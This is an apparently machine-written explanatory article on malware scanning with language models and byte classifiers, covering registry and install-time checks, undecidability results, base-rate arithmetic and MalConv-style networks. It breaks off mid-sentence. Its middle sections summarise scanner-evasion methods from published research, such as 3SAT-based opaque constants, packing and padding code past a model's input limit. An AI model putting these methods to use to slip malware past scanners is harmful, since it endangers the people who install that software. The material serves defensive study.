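# Language models as malware scanners: reading the bytes of downloaded software before it is installed

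## What a scan before installation does, and what a model can be shown

Malware is software that harms the person who runs it, for instance by stealing passwords or encrypting files for ransom. A malware scanner inspects files to stop such software, ideally before it runs. For decades, scanners relied mostly on patterns written by human analysts. Vendors and researchers have since added models trained on large collections of harmful and harmless files. The newest additions are large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a sequence continues.

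### From the server to the first run

Suppose a developer types a one-line command to install a package, a bundle of reusable code, that contains a small Windows program. The package is stored on a registry, a public server where programmers share packages. The largest registry is npm, which serves JavaScript. GitHub, which runs npm, says more than 30,000 packages are published there each day.

A scan at the registry protects every later user. Under the rules in GitHub's *npm publish-time malware scanning and dual-use metadata* (2026), npm scans each new package before anyone can install it, then publishes it, holds it for manual review or blocks it. The wait is typically about five minutes, but it can reach fifteen or more at busy times or for large packages. GitHub had already been scanning every package for months, but OpenSourceMalware's *npm prepublication malware scanning* points out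 that those scans ran after publication, so people could install a malicious release while the scan was running. Honest publishers now have to wait, and some of them write security tools that closely resemble malware. GitHub asks these publishers to declare such "dual-use" content and include a text file explaining it, but the declaration does not guarantee publication.

The file may pass through a download gateway on its way to the developer. This is a machine that a company routes its traffic through to inspect what employees download. A gateway has to work quickly, because someone is waiting for the file, and it often has little memory. *Binary BPE* (Bommarito, 2025) mentions malware scanners embedded in gateways as a use for compact models.

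The next check can happen in the package manager, the program on the developer's machine that fetches the package and its dependencies. It can refuse a release or wait before installing it. Waiting only gives other people's scanners time to detect malware. The package manager pnpm has enforced a 24-hour wait by default since April 2026, according to the blogger Robert. Dependabot, a GitHub service that proposes updates to a project's packages, now waits at least three days after a release before proposing it, except for security fixes.

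The operating system has the last chance to check a program before it runs. Windows marks files that come from the internet, and opening a marked program from the desktop triggers a reputation check and a scan by any registered antivirus product, as the blog text/plain (2016) describes. The reputation check, SmartScreen, warns about any program that has not yet built up a record, which Microsoft treats as a higher risk in itself. Microsoft's antivirus, Defender, checks files in steps, and Microsoft lists small machine-learning models on the device among the early ones. If the local checks are inconclusive, Defender sends a description of the file to a cloud service, which often answers within milliseconds. If doubt remains, the service can request the file itself, scan it and run it in isolation. According to Microsoft's *Turn on block at first sight*, Defender locks a downloaded file during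 this analysis.

Developers who distribute Mac software outside the App Store submit it to Apple for a scan before release. If the scan is clean, Apple issues a "ticket" for the software, according to its *Protecting against malware in macOS*. When the user first opens the software, a macOS component called Gatekeeper checks for evidence of that scan and, according to Apple's *Gatekeeper and runtime protection in macOS*, confirms that nobody has altered the file since. Another component, XProtect, compares the program with known malware at first launch and again whenever the program or Apple's list of malware patterns changes.

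For the developer in the example, many of the Windows protections may never start. Package managers run from the command line, and according to text/plain, marked files that a user launches from a command prompt or PowerShell skip the checks and prompts. An antivirus product that watches every file may still catch the program, but much of the screening is left to the registry.

### Harm during installation

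Installing sounds like copying. For many packages it also means running code.

An npm package can name scripts that run before, during or after its installation. Some packages need them, for example to compile a component for the user's machine. Until recently npm ran these scripts automatically for every dependency, with whatever access the developer's account had. Install scripts appeal to attackers because the malicious code can run before any application uses the package. In September 2025 a self-replicating worm, Shai-Hulud, spread through malicious post-install scripts in popular packages whose maintainers' accounts the attackers had taken over. It stole several types of secrets, and GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) reports the removal of more than 500 compromised packages.

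Version 12 of npm, whose general release GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), turns install scripts off unless the developer approves them. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm would start compiling certain packages even when they named no install script, so version 12 stops that too.

Python has a similar weakness. Its packages come either as source distributions, which the user's machine must build, or as ready-built "wheels". A source distribution may include a script named setup.py, and Cisco Talos' *The serpents tongue luring the python out of its den* warns that this script runs automatically during installation or download. A cautious user who downloads a package to inspect it before installing could therefore run the script unintentionally. ActiveState's *Python packages execute malicious code automatically*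 explains that the installer runs setup.py to learn which other packages it must fetch. Wheels avoid this, and Python's installer looks for them first, but not every package has one.

A scan at first launch comes too late to stop an attack that runs during installation. Blocking installation scripts removes the earliest trigger, but the malicious code stays in place and can still run when an application loads the package.

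### What the file contains

The Windows program in the example is a PE (Portable Executable) file, the standard Windows format for programs and libraries. It starts with headers, which specify how much memory Windows should set aside and where everything else in the file is. Next come a table of sections and then the sections, usually at least one of code and one of data, as MSDN Magazine explains in a tour of the format. Code sections hold instructions for the processor, and data sections hold things like the program's variables. The section names are there for human readers, and Windows will run a file even if its code is in a section named FOOBAR.

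The import table and the resources section also matter to a scanner. The import table lists the outside libraries and functions that the program uses, with one entry per library. *An In-Depth Look into the Win32 Portable Executable File Format, Part 2* (Pietrek, 2002) describes its structure. A calculator that imports functions for writing into other programs' memory, for example, deserves closer inspection. The list can be incomplete, because a program can also look up a function by name while it runs. The resources section holds items such as icons and dialog boxes in a tree of folders, and the program's author can also store a second program there.

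Linux, macOS and Android use their own formats (ELF, Mach-O and APK). Packages on npm and its Python counterpart, PyPI, are mostly archives of readable source code, sometimes with compiled programs like this one inside.

### Signatures, static analysis and dynamic analysis

The oldest way to judge a file is to compare it with known malware. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from all of a file's bytes. It identifies one exact file, because changing even a single byte changes the hash. A malware signature, which is unrelated to the digital signature that confirms who published a file, describes a pattern that related malicious files share. Apple says XProtect's signatures are more generic than a hash and can find variants that Apple has never seen. But they still depend on someone having seen related malware before.

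Static analysis means examining a program without running it. Signature matching is a simple example. More advanced methods map which functions call which, or trace the paths that execution could take. Dynamic analysis means running the program in an isolated environment, called a sandbox, and recording what it does, such as which files it opens and which servers it contacts. Static analysis can cover code that would run only on a certain date or only inside one company, if the analyst or model can understand that code. Dynamic analysis works even when the code is unreadable, but it records only what happened during that run, and some malware hides its malicious behavior when it detects a sandbox.

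### Three ways to show a program to a model

A model can read a file's raw bytes, or it can read text that another tool has produced from them by disassembly (translation into processor instructions) or decompilation (reconstruction of approximate source code). It can also run the analysis tools itself and choose what to look at.

Here is a function of fifteen bytes as a 64-bit Windows program might store it, with each byte written as two hexadecimal digits:

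```
85 D2 74 0A 80 31 5A 48 FF C1 FF CA 75 F6 C3
```

Disassembly turns the same bytes into seven instructions:

```
      test  edx, edx              ; is the count zero?
      je    done                  ; if so, stop
next: xor   byte ptr [rcx], 5Ah   ; change one byte
      inc   rcx                   ; move to the next byte
      dec   edx                   ; lower the count
      jne   next                  ; repeat until zero
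done: ret
```

The remarks on the right are for the reader; a disassembler supplies only the instructions. A decompiler might produce this:

```
void FUN_140001000(byte *param_1, int param_2)
{
  while (param_2 != 0) {
    *param_1 = *param_1 ^ 0x5a;
    param_1 = param_1 + 1;
    param_2 = param_2 - 1;
  }
}
```

The function combines every byte in a stretch of memory with the constant 5A by "exclusive or", an operation that scrambles the data and, on a second pass, restores it. The decompiled version is the easiest to read, although its names are placeholders because the programmer's own were lost in compilation. None of the versions shows what the function is for. The loop could be keeping players out of a game's artwork or hiding the address of the server a trojan reports to. Finding out requires looking elsewhere in the program, which is why *Beyond Raw Bytes*, by Kurlandski, Berger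 and colleagues, argues that a malware model has to take in the whole program.

Converting a program's bytes into a more readable form takes time. Kurlandski and colleagues prepared Windows programs with Ghidra, a widely used reverse-engineering tool. On a multicore server, cutting the executable sections out of a file took about a millisecond. Disassembly took 8 seconds per file on average, and decompilation took 14. Those delays are acceptable for a registry that already keeps publishers waiting for five minutes, but mostly too long for a gateway. Ghidra also sometimes returned badly malformed output without warning when a program's developers had compressed or encrypted it.

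A model that operates its own tools works more like a human analyst. It might request the import table, find a function that writes into other processes, use Ghidra to decompile the code that calls it, and choose its next step from the result. The model doesn't have to read everything, but it may never open the part that matters. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and Challenges of Large Language Models for Reverse Engineering*, see promise in models that reason with the help of tools, but warn that these models still invent findings and have a poor understanding of what machine code does.

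For npm and Python packages the choice is often simpler, since the model can read the source code as it stands.

### Why bytes are hard for a language model

A language model reads tokens, which in an ordinary model are whole words, pieces of words and punctuation learned from text. Machine code does not follow the rules of text. The first byte of the function above, 85, cannot begin a character in UTF-8, the usual encoding for text. The next byte, D2, can begin one, but not with 74 after it, and FF never occurs in valid UTF-8. A user can avoid this problem by typing the bytes as hexadecimal digits, but each byte then takes up at least two characters, and the model has to interpret the digits using patterns it learned from things like color codes.

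File length is the other obstacle. A 100-kilobyte program becomes about 100,000 tokens when read byte by byte, and Bommarito says executables range from 100 kilobytes to 100 megabytes. A model that can read a million tokens at once could take in one megabyte. Splitting the file into pieces makes it fit, but may separate the scrambling loop from the code that uses its output.

Byte classifiers are neural networks that learn to label a file malicious or benign from its raw bytes. They produce no text, so they need only the 256 possible byte values. This avoids the vocabulary problem but not the length problem. Some developers instead give a language model new tokens learned from binaries, as in *Large Byte Model* (Störtz, Servia-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026).

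### Packing, obfuscation and entropy

Obfuscation means rewriting code so that it behaves the same but is harder to understand. Packing is one form of it: the author compresses or encrypts the program and adds a small piece of code that restores the original in memory at run time. *LLM4CodeRE* (2026), a paper on decompiling malware, describes both static and dynamic methods as often brittle against such tricks. In a packed file, a static scanner finds the small restoring routine and a large block that looks like noise. Entropy puts a number on the noise. If *p*ᵢ is the share of a file's bytes that have the value *i*, the entropy is

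H = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

with the sum running over the values that occur. It is 0 when every byte is the same and reaches 8 bits per byte when all 256 values are equally common. Packed files score high. So do photographs and the compressed installers of perfectly honest companies, which makes high entropy a hint and no more. Bommarito drew a line at 7.0 bits per byte to keep compressed, encrypted or random blocks out of a training set. Low entropy is no certificate of innocence either. The fifteen-byte function above would hide a web address from anyone searching for it and leave the entropy of that stretch of data exactly where it was, since it swaps each byte value for another and leaves the proportions alone.

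### Counting a scanner's mistakes

To define the error measures, suppose a scanner checks 30,000 packages, roughly a day's worth on npm, and 300 of them are malicious.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 270 | 30 | 300 |
| Benign | 297 | 29,403 | 29,700 |
| Total | 567 | 29,433 | 30,000 |

The base rate is the share of malicious files among all files scanned, here 300 out of 30,000, or 1%. Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of malicious files that the scanner flags, here 270 out of 300, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags, here 297 out of 29,700, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged files that are malicious, here 270 out of 567, or about 48%. Precision would be lower if malware were rarer.

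More than half of a scanner's alarms can be false even if its false positive rate is only 1%. The invented base rate is plausible, since GitHub finds malicious code in hundreds of newly published packages a day. In April 2026 GitHub had a human confirm each detection before acting on it, because at npm's volume even a 1% false positive rate would disrupt hundreds of legitimate releases a day.

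## What theory says: undecidability and rare malware

Any scanner that always gives a verdict must get some programs wrong. Fred Cohen proved this in the 1980s for computer viruses, one kind of malware. Cohen defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include a copy of itself, possibly altered, whether or not it also does damage. This makes "virus" a precise term, unlike "malicious". In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans gives the example of a program that replaces the advertisements on web pages, which could be malware or an ad blocker that the owner installed on purpose.

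### The contradictory virus

Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, starts by supposing that someone has written a perfect detector, D. It accepts any program, always finishes, and returns "true" for a virus and "false" for anything else. An attacker could then write a program that includes D as a subroutine:

```
contradictory_virus:
    if D(contradictory_virus) is false:
        infect another program
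```

If D returns "true" for this program, the program does nothing, so it is not a virus and D was wrong. If D returns "false", the program infects another one, so it is a virus and D was wrong. Since a perfect detector cannot be wrong, no perfect detector exists. Computer scientists call a problem undecidable when no program can answer it correctly for every input in finite time. Alan Turing used a similar argument in the 1930s for the halting problem, the question of whether a program will ever stop.

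The same trick rules out a perfect test of whether two programs are versions of the same virus. Two programs can each run the test on the pair, then print different numbers if the result is "equivalent" and behave identically if it is "different". Scanners that look for relatives of known malware therefore can't be perfect either.

Cohen argued that watching a program run does not avoid the problem, using the example of a compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits the definition of a virus, but only when someone gives it the right input. To know in advance whether a run will be harmful, an observer has to judge that input by its appearance, which is the same problem as in the first proof. The argument doesn't apply to a monitor that blocks forbidden actions as a program attempts them, because such a monitor doesn't have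 to predict anything. Evans sees no theoretical reason why it could not be perfect, provided that somebody can define the forbidden behavior precisely enough.

### Rice's theorem

Cohen's proof also works for program behaviors other than infection. Rice's theorem, from Henry Gordon Rice's 1951 dissertation, states that every property of what a program does is undecidable, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of the program's text, such as whether a file contains a certain sequence of bytes. Any scanner can check for such a sequence, which is all that a simple signature requires.

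Evans shows that a perfect virus detector would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible. Given any program P, we can redirect its file changes to temporary copies so that it can't infect anything, then add an instruction to infect a file once P has finished. The combined program is a virus if P eventually stops and harmless if P runs forever, so a perfect detector could tell whether any program stops. The same argument works if the added instruction steals a password instead of infecting a file.

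### A virus that no detector handles perfectly

Cohen's proof shows that every detector fails on some virus. It leaves open whether every virus has some detector that detects it perfectly, which is what a company that has captured a virus mostly cares about. Chess and White showed that at least one virus has no such detector, in a paper that Juan Tapiador's blog post *Two impossibility results in computer virology* (3OHA, 2024) dates to 2000.

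Their virus rewrites itself as it spreads. Each copy starts by running a subroutine on its own code. If the subroutine returns "true", the copy exits. Otherwise, the copy replaces the subroutine with a random program and spreads. If an analyst writes a detector, C, for this virus, one possible copy has C itself as its subroutine, because the replacement is random. If C flags that copy, the copy exits without spreading, so the alarm was false. If C passes it, the copy spreads, so C has missed a working virus.

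The analyst could still catch every copy by flagging all programs built this way, including the harmless ones. Chess and White rule out a guarantee of no false positives, even for an analyst who has the virus in hand and understands it completely. *Detecting Traditional Packers, Decisively* (Bueno, Compton and colleagues, 2013) cites a related result by Filiol and colleagues that no series of statistical tests can reduce the probability of a false positive to zero.

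### What changes on a real computer

The undecidability proofs assume unlimited memory and time, which no computer has. A program with limited memory must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. A scanner could in principle run the program until one of these happens, but there are far too many possible states for this to work in practice. Evans considers a computer with 16 kilobytes of memory, which can be in 2 to the power of 131,072 states, a number with more than 39,000 digits (the essay mistakenly gives 81).

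Bueno and colleagues studied how limits on memory and time affect how hard it is to decide whether a program will ever unpack itself, as packed malware does. They define unpacking as a program changing its own instructions or starting to execute its data. The question is undecidable without limits but decidable when memory is limited. Deciding whether some input makes the program unpack within a given number of steps is NP-complete. A correct input can be verified quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

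Bueno and colleagues find this encouraging, because hardware engineers have made progress on problems just as hard. Tools for proving circuits correct could handle about 16 one-bit memory cells in the early 1980s and around 5,000 three decades later. But a program has vastly more memory than that, and the results don't cover a harder form of obfuscation in which the malware includes its own interpreter.

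Even with a time limit, a scanner can't always be right and always save time by reading programs instead of running them. Pérez-Acle (2026) proves this in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, using another contradictory program, which runs the scanner on its own code and then does the opposite of what the scanner predicted. Any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong, so an always-correct scanner must spend about as long on its hardest case as it would take to run the program to the time limit. Faster scanners must make mistakes or sometimes decline to answer. Pérez-Acle places learned classifiers in this group, which includes any language model that scans files in less time than they take to run.

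Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% performed a forbidden operation. Among the longest programs, a test that ran only the first eight steps missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and a test that ran 32 steps missed 0.2%. With 128 or more steps, the test missed none at any program length, excluding programs whose true behavior the experiment could not settle. Hard cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to be hard to check, but malware authors do design such programs, and short random programs are a poor model of commercial software.

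The contradictory programs are an unlikely threat because attackers have easier ways to evade a scanner. Each of these programs has to contain the scanner or call it, and malware that included a large language model would be many gigabytes in size.

### Code that resists static analysis

Static analysis relies on reading the many constants in a program, such as the address of the next piece of code to run. In *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection* (2007), Moser, Kruegel and Kirda replaced these constants with short calculations that always give the same result but are hard to work out without running the program.

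Moser and colleagues built their strongest hidden constants from a logic puzzle called 3SAT. A 3SAT formula has many clauses, each with three true-or-false terms, and the task is to find values that make every clause true. They generated formulas that almost certainly have no solution. When the program runs, it fills in random values and tests the formula, which fails every time, so the result is always 0. To prove that from the code, an analyst has to show that the formula has no solution, and no fast general method for this is known. Each formula hides one bit, and a series of them can hide a whole address. Moser and colleagues used hidden constants to conceal where the code jumps, where it keeps its variables and which entries of the import table it uses.

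They then rewrote three worms, programs that spread over networks, and checked that they still worked. Four commercial scanners had recognized all three originals. After the rewrite, Kaspersky and Ikarus missed all three, while McAfee and AntiVir missed one each. The remaining detections depended at least partly on byte patterns in the data sections, which the rewrite had not changed. Changing a few of those bytes defeated the remaining detections. A more advanced research tool, which looked for code that copies its own program file, also missed all three worms.

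This kind of evasion has a tolerable overhead. When Moser and colleagues applied the simpler version of their method to ordinary Linux programs, the code grew by an average of 237%, and programs that use the processor heavily ran about 50% slower. Their test of evasion used a small sample, three worms and the scanners of 2007, and the hardness of 3SAT applies to the worst case. Targeted shortcuts have since defeated one such construct with high probability. But an attacker only has to change the construct, and the defender then needs a new shortcut.

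Hiding a program's addresses from static analysis stops working once the program runs, because the processor needs the real addresses. Moser and colleagues concluded that static analysis needs to be combined with dynamic analysis.

### Mistakes, abstentions and refusals

Undecidability doesn't mean that a scanner must often be wrong. Cohen noted that one can build a scanner to catch any particular virus, and a virus to evade any particular scanner. He suggested accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms in order to catch many viruses. A scanner can also avoid all false alarms by flagging nothing, or avoid missing any malware by flagging everything.

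A scanner can also return "unknown" and pass the file to a sandbox or a person. npm does something similar when it holds a package for manual review. Returning "unknown" keeps the scanner's verdicts reliable, but something or someone else has to review the undecided files, and an attacker can produce as many of them as he likes.

The strictest option is to block whatever the scanner can't analyze. Pérez-Acle's example is the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe, and it rejects some safe ones. That is tolerable for small extensions, which developers can rewrite until they pass, but it would be much harder to impose on all downloaded software. Moser and colleagues point out that honest companies also obfuscate their programs, for example to protect intellectual property, so a rule against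 obfuscation would produce false alarms.

### Why rare malware makes most alarms false

How many false alarms a scanner can afford depends on how rare malware is. Let *b* be the base rate, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, and suppose a scanner checks *N* files. Of these, *bN* are malicious, and the scanner flags *bRN* of them. The other (1 − *b*)*N* are benign, and it flags (1 − *b*)*FN* of those. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms cancels *N* and gives the precision:

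precision = *bR* / (*bR* + (1 − *b*)*F*)

This is Bayes' rule, which turns the probability of an alarm given malware into the probability of malware given an alarm.

One laboratory test gave a recall of 98.58% and a false positive rate of 1.94%. If 100 of a million downloads were malicious, a scanner with those rates would flag about 99 of the malicious files, along with about 19,400 of the 999,900 benign ones. Its precision would be about 0.5%, or one real detection in roughly 200 alarms.

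Better recall would barely help. With a perfect 100%, precision would still be about 0.5%, because the false alarms would all remain. For half of the alarms to be true, *bR* must equal (1 − *b*)*F*, which gives

*F* = *bR* / (1 − *b*) = 0.0001 × 0.9858 / 0.9999 ≈ 0.0000986

or about 0.01%. The scanner could afford one false alarm per 10,000 benign files, nearly 200 times fewer than it produces. For nine true alarms in ten, the limit would be about one in 90,000.

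A scanner with low precision can still be useful. If a company blocked every flagged file, the number of malicious downloads would fall from 100 to one or two. But the company would also block 19,400 downloads of harmless software, and people who get that many false alarms tend to try to turn the scanner off.

Axelsson brought this argument into computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). He imagined a small network that produces a million log records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one harmless record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. If the false alarm rate were one in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms would be true. Axelsson assumed these base rates instead of measuring them. He also drew on studies of operators in places like power stations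 and paper mills, which suggested that most would lose all faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false.

### How the answer moves with the base rate

The 100 malicious files in a million are an assumption too. Here is the same scanner at other base rates:

| Malicious share of files | Precision at *F* = 1.94% | *F* at which half the alarms are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.05% | 0.001% |
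| 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 34% | 1% |
| 10% | 85% | 11% |
| 50% | 98% | 99% |

When malware is rare and recall is high, the false positive rate must be about as low as the base rate for half of the alarms to be true. Laboratory results can therefore overstate a scanner's precision on downloads where malware is rare. The scanner in the last row would have a precision of 98% on a test collection that is half malware, but 199 out of 200 of its alarms would be false in the million-download example.

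GitHub's counts suggest that very roughly 1% of new npm packages are malware. The true rate may be higher, because the counts include only the malware that GitHub finds. Among downloads, the rate is probably much lower on an ordinary day, because people mostly download well-known packages. But it could jump within hours when attackers take over a popular package, as they did with Shai-Hulud.

A second check benefits from a higher base rate because it examines only files the first one flagged. In the million-download example, it would receive about 19,500 files, of which 99 are malicious. If it had the same error rates as the first scanner and its mistakes were independent, it would raise about 97 true alarms and 376 false ones, increasing precision to about 20%. Two models trained on similar files will probably wrongly flag many of the same harmless installers, so the real gain would be smaller.

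Proof that ordinary code can check helps more than a second opinion. Dolan-Gavitt's 2025 talk, *AI Agents for Offsec with Zero False Positives*, describes the same problem in the search for security flaws, where language models asked whether a flaw was real gave very high false positive rates. The security company XBOW therefore required its models to supply checkable proof. In one method, the company hides a random string on a server, and a model must return the string to show that it broke in. A malware scanner could similarly plant a fake password in a sandbox and watch whether the suspect program sends it out. Pérez-Acle's results allow for this because a finite record can prove that a program did something forbidden, although no such record can clear every safe program. The test can still miss malware that recognizes the sandbox and leaves the password alone.

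## Laboratory tests of classifiers trained on raw bytes

A byte classifier learns from labeled examples rather than from detection rules written by people. Its developers collect many thousands of files labeled malicious or benign, and a training algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers, called parameters, until its verdicts mostly match the labels. The developers then measure its accuracy on labeled files kept out of training. Published accuracies often exceed 90%, but how well they predict results on real downloads depends on how the developers chose, dated and labeled the files.

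### MalConv, layer by layer

In 2017 most learned malware detectors relied on features, measurements chosen in advance by experts, such as the entropy of a section or the functions in the import table. *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* (Raff, Barker and colleagues, 2017) introduced MalConv, a neural network that reads up to two million bytes of a Windows program directly.

The first layer, the embedding, replaces each byte with a list of eight numbers that the network learns during training. Without it, the network would treat bytes with similar values as similar in meaning. In the fifteen-byte function shown earlier, the bytes 74 and 75 have neighboring values but begin opposite instructions, "jump if zero" and "jump if not zero".

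The second layer is a gated convolution. It cuts the file into blocks of 500 bytes and applies 128 filters to each block. A filter is a learned pattern, and its output is high when the block resembles the pattern. A second set of 128 filters, applied to the same blocks, produces a gate for each output, a number between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each output by its gate, so a gate near 0 suppresses the output.

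The third layer, global max pooling, keeps only the highest result that each filter reached anywhere in the file. If *A*ₖ(*b*) is the output of filter *k* on block *b*, *G*ₖ(*b*) is the output of its partner in the second set, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, the layer computes

*z*ₖ = max over all blocks *b* of *A*ₖ(*b*) · σ(*G*ₖ(*b*))

A two-million-byte file has 4,000 blocks and therefore 512,000 gated outputs, of which the network keeps 128. The last part of the network uses these 128 numbers to classify the file.

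Taking the maximum suits Windows programs because their parts can appear in almost any order, and the maximum is the same wherever the pattern occurs. It also suits malware injected into a normal program, because an average over 4,000 blocks would obscure the one malicious block.

Raff and colleagues settled on this simple design after trying more elaborate ones. Networks with up to 13 convolutional layers were less accurate. Networks trained on separate chunks of each file reached up to 95% accuracy on the training files, but only 65% to 80% on new ones. Most chunks of a malicious file are harmless, so a network trained to label them all malicious ends up memorizing them.

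MalConv was trained on 400,000 files from an antivirus company, half of them malicious. It was then tested on other files from the same company and on a second collection, which combined benign files from a clean Windows installation and common applications with malware from VirusShare, a public archive. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on malicious and benign files, was 89.6% on the company's files and 88.1% on the second collection. With two million training files, it rose to 90.9% and 94.0%, but training took a month on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs).

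Max pooling also let the researchers see which blocks had influenced a classification, since it keeps only each filter's highest value, which comes from one block. In a sample of 224 files, about 60% of these blocks were in the header. The rest were in sections such as resources, code and data. An older method, which looks for short byte sequences, had taken almost all of its information from the header.

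### Reading past the first two megabytes

MalConv processed only the first two million bytes of a file, so an attacker could evade it by placing the malicious code after that point. Many harmless programs are also longer than this limit. In EMBER2018, a collection of 800,000 labeled Windows files, 14.2% of the files exceeded it. Raising the limit was impractical because training already needed 128 gigabytes of GPU memory, nearly all of it to store intermediate results for every position in the file.

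*Classifying Sequences of Extreme Length with Constant Memory Applied to Malware Detection* (Raff, Fleshman and colleagues, 2020) removed the limit by taking advantage of the way max pooling discards most of those results. The method first scans the file in overlapping chunks and records only where each filter reaches its maximum. It then copies the stretches that produced those maxima into one short sequence and trains the network on that. Memory use fell to 1.1 gigabytes, and one pass through the training files took 70 minutes instead of 21.5 hours. The network could now read every file in the collection, including one of 271 megabytes.

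Reading whole files closed the loophole but did not improve accuracy, which was 91.1% compared with 91.3% before. The improvement came from a second change. MalConv examines each block separately, so it cannot learn, for instance, that encryption code is more suspicious in a program that also opens the user's files. The new network has two halves. One reads the whole file and condenses it into a list of numbers, *g*. The other looks for features, and at each position *t* it multiplies its result *x*ₜ by a gate that depends on *g*:

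*x*ₜ · σ(*x*ₜᵀ tanh(*W*ᵀ*g*))

Here *W* is a table of learned weights, and tanh squeezes numbers into the range from −1 to 1. A gate close to 0 suppresses whatever the network detected at that position. In one malicious file, the web addresses the attacker used to control the malware were more than 6,000 bytes from the code that connected to the internet. Ten filters selected the connection code when the network had the gate, and none did when it didn't.

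This version reached an accuracy of 93.3%. Raff and colleagues call it "MalConv with GCG" (global channel gating), *Delphi Scanner* (2026) calls it MalConv2, and Kurlandski and colleagues call it MalConvGCT. Later work, such as *Bytes to Threats* (2026), has moved toward transformers, the design behind most large language models.

Features chosen by experts still worked better than raw bytes on EMBER2018. A classifier using expert features had a ROC AUC of 99.6%, compared with 98.0% for MalConvGCT. ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen malicious file a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one, so MalConvGCT ranked about five times as many pairs in the wrong order. However, Raff and colleagues cite work at the antivirus company Avast in which adding a byte network to the company's own features improved accuracy by 4%.

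### Do larger networks and decompiled code help?

MalConvGCT is tiny compared with a language model. Kurlandski and colleagues tested whether larger networks and training on unlabeled data, the methods behind language models, would detect more malware. They gave their networks only each program's code, because malware acts through its instructions and attackers can easily alter much of the rest. Each network read the code as bytes, as disassembly or as decompiled C-like text, and a combined model read all three.

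The researchers grouped frequent sequences into tokens from a vocabulary of 16,384. This, along with keeping only the code, made the input up to 159 times shorter than the raw file. It was still too long for an ordinary transformer, which compares every token with every other and needs four times the memory when the input doubles in length. They therefore used two designs whose memory use grows in proportion to length. HRRFormer combines information from all tokens into one compressed summary, then uses it to process each token. Mamba reads the tokens in order and updates a running summary. Each network had about 60 million parameters, 24 times as many as MalConvGCT, and had versions that read in one direction or both.

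Before teaching the networks to detect malware, Kurlandski and colleagues pretrained them on a little over 800,000 programs without labels. The one-directional networks had to predict the next token, and the others to fill in the 25% of tokens that the researchers had hidden. Mamba made better predictions than HRRFormer. Decompiled code was easier to predict than disassembly, which was easier than bytes.

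For the detection test, they used programs dated between 2010 and 2020, with 25,000 for training and 8,000 later ones for testing. Half of each set was malicious. The best result came from the one-directional Mamba, whose accuracy appears here beside MalConvGCT's:

| Network and input | Accuracy without pretraining | Accuracy with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba, code bytes | 90.2% | 97.3% |
| Mamba, disassembly | 87.4% | 96.4% |
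| Mamba, decompiled code | 81.0% | 96.5% |
| Mamba, all three | 95.1% | 95.7% |
| MalConvGCT, raw bytes | 97.0% | not tested |

The best large network beat the small one by 0.3 percentage points, or 24 files out of 8,000. This gap is too small to establish which is better, because chance in the choice of test files could shift either score by about 0.4 points, and the large network's 97.3% is the best result from 16 pretrained models. Decompiled code was easier to predict during pretraining than code bytes, but it led to slightly worse detection.

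The larger networks were also slower. MalConvGCT took 0.07 seconds per file on a GPU, while the others took 0.26 to 0.46 seconds, with the best-scoring Mamba at the slow end. These times exclude disassembly and decompilation, which take far longer. Even the slowest network could read the code bytes of 30,000 files, about a day's packages on npm, in under four hours on one GPU. Pretraining the best-scoring Mamba took 376 GPU hours and training it to detect malware took another 41, compared with about 3 for MalConvGCT.

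Pretraining improved scores by 1.1% on average across all tasks and measures. Its effect on detection depended on the model's design. In the eight comparisons of Mamba models with and without pretraining, pretraining raised accuracy by an average of about 6 percentage points. In the eight HRRFormer comparisons, it lowered accuracy by an average of about 1 point.

Kurlandski and colleagues also report a maximum gain of 28.6% from pretraining. In their results table, this gain belongs to the one-directional HRRFormer reading disassembly, where accuracy rose from 50.0% to 78.6%. Their text attributes it to the same network reading code bytes, but the table shows that pretraining lowered accuracy there from 80.8% to 57.1%. Half the test files were malware, so the network's 50.0% accuracy on disassembly before pretraining was no better than chance. Even after the gain, it was far less accurate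 than MalConvGCT.

Large networks had a clearer advantage in describing what malware does. A separate test required the networks to pick a program's behaviors, such as stealing passwords, from a list of 50. The Jaccard index scores each answer by dividing the number of behaviors in both the answer and the label by the number in either. MalConvGCT scored 0.322. The best pretrained Mamba scored 0.454, but a Mamba without pretraining scored 0.453, so the advantage came from the network's design. The best large network and MalConvGCT were almost tied at sorting malware into 522 families of related programs, with average recalls of 40.9% and 40.7%.

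The comparison cannot separate the effect of the network from that of the input, because MalConvGCT read the first million bytes of each file, including headers and data that the large networks never received. It also included no classifier based on expert features, which Kurlandski and colleagues call the industry standard in their conference slides. A server could extract those features in 7 to 14 milliseconds per file. The researchers also left out packed programs, on which accuracy dropped in a separate check.

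### Copies of the same program

While preparing their data, Kurlandski and colleagues found that many malicious files contained identical code. The 1.9 million malware files that made up nearly all of their collection came from Sorel, a public dataset that researchers often use for training. These files contained only 720,000 distinct programs, and four of those programs accounted for 10% of the files. In contrast, 95% of the benign files from another dataset, Assemblage, had no copy.

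Copies distort a test when one lands in the training set and another in the test set, because a network can then succeed by recognizing a program that it has already seen. Kurlandski and colleagues trained MalConvGCT with and without the copies to measure the effect:

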